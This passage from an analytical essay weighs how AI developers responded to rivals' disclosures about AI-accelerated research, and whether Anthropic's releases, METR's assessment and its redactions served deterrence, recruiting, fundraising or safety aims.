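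Altman dismissed Anthropic's presentation of Mythos Preview as "fear-based marketing." This doesn't show that OpenAI doubted the model's abilities, because a chief executive who thought a rival had pulled ahead would have good reason to play down the lead in public to keep customers and staff, even while telling researchers to catch up.

In September 2026, Anthropic published its 26% figure and OpenAI announced its research intern. OpenAI had committed to that month eleven months earlier, so it didn't choose the month in response to Anthropic's figure, though it could have chosen the exact day because of a rival.

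OpenAI also kept its public target of March 2028 for an automated researcher after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview and published its code figure. This is only weak evidence that the disclosures did not strongly alarm or discourage OpenAI, because a company can change its internal schedule without changing a public target, and finishing early looks better than announcing an earlier date and missing it.

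The Navier–Stokes episode, in which OpenAI responded to a rumor about mathematics, is still the best evidence that news of a rival's progress changed a developer's plans. None of the disclosures in the table has as clear an effect. Changes in hiring would be hard to attribute to a rival's announcement because people often move between these companies. It is also too early to see most possible responses to METR's assessment, since a company that changed its plans in November might not finish the resulting training run for months.

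Forecasters were the ones who visibly changed their minds after METR's assessment. Cotra called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. According to Mowshowitz, even Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was less surprised, because Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier. Other developers were probably even less surprised, because they have internal data and may have seen the same thing in their own research.

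### Why the companies disclosed

Deterrence is the hardest motive to find evidence for, partly because no company would admit to it. A developer trying to discourage its rivals would want to show that it was ahead. Anthropic compared itself only with its past, and it invited competitors to publish their figures, which might have shown that it was behind. In September it also called on the whole industry to slow down. A company that merely wanted to discourage its rivals would not need to limit its own research, although Anthropic could also protect its lead if everyone slowed equally.

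The wish to recruit researchers explains the publication of the AlphaEvolve paper fairly well, because the paper earned its researchers scientific credit for a method that other people could use. Anthropic's statistics give its researchers no such credit. The statistics might still attract people who want to work where progress is fastest, or put off people who find the pace frightening.

Fundraising is harder to dismiss as a motive. Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly in the largest such sale ever (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). According to Cotra, the week METR published its assessment, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

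An investor could read that sentence as a warning or an advertisement. A company selling shares in the United States has to disclose important risks, so Anthropic's lawyers might have wanted the sentence even if its executives did not. The timing is therefore weaker evidence for the fundraising explanation than it seems.

Anthropic's public figure in August also fits badly with a wish to impress investors, since a company that wanted to look fast would have rounded its estimate up to two. But two was Anthropic's own threshold, and reaching it would attract more scrutiny of its safety measures. Anthropic may only have wanted to avoid that scrutiny more than it wanted to advertise.

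The best evidence for a safety motive is that Anthropic allowed METR to contradict it. METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold, which a press release would not have mentioned. However, a reviewer's criticism also makes it more convincing when it confirms that a company's research has accelerated, so Anthropic may have gained credibility with investors.

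We can partly separate Anthropic's motives for its disclosures about Mythos Preview by asking who needed each piece of information. Defenders needed to know about the vulnerabilities, and Anthropic gave up sales by restricting access to the model. Defenders did not need to know that the model made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. Altman's remark may therefore be fair about that figure but not about the warning. People who worry about automated research would still want to see the figure, whatever Anthropic's reason for publishing it.

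Kaplan's statement is similarly useful to both lawmakers and investors. The figure of 10²⁶ operations is also the threshold above which California's 2025 AI safety law treats a model as a frontier model. If Anthropic can build leading models with less computing than that, lawmakers who want to control the pace of AI need to measure something else. Investors can also learn from the statement that Anthropic gets more out of its computing than they had thought.

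The redactions fit both a commercial motive and a safety motive. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, McCandlish gave two reasons for them: Anthropic had a commercial interest in keeping the details private, and competitors might use them to speed up their own research. A company would hide such details whether it cared only about its lead or only about slowing the race.

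Anthropic's reply to a British parliamentary committee may help to distinguish these motives. The House of Commons committee that covers business and science asked for the unredacted report, and on December 4 Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused (White, 2026). White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them hard to verify, but repeated that the missing information could accelerate other developers.

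The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, writing that the refusal reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition before public safety and asking for a confidential copy by December 11. Rivals would gain nothing from a report the committee kept secret, so Anthropic's original objection would no longer apply. Anthropic could still refuse because it feared a leak, and that fear would again be reasonable whether it wanted to protect its lead or avoid speeding up everyone else.
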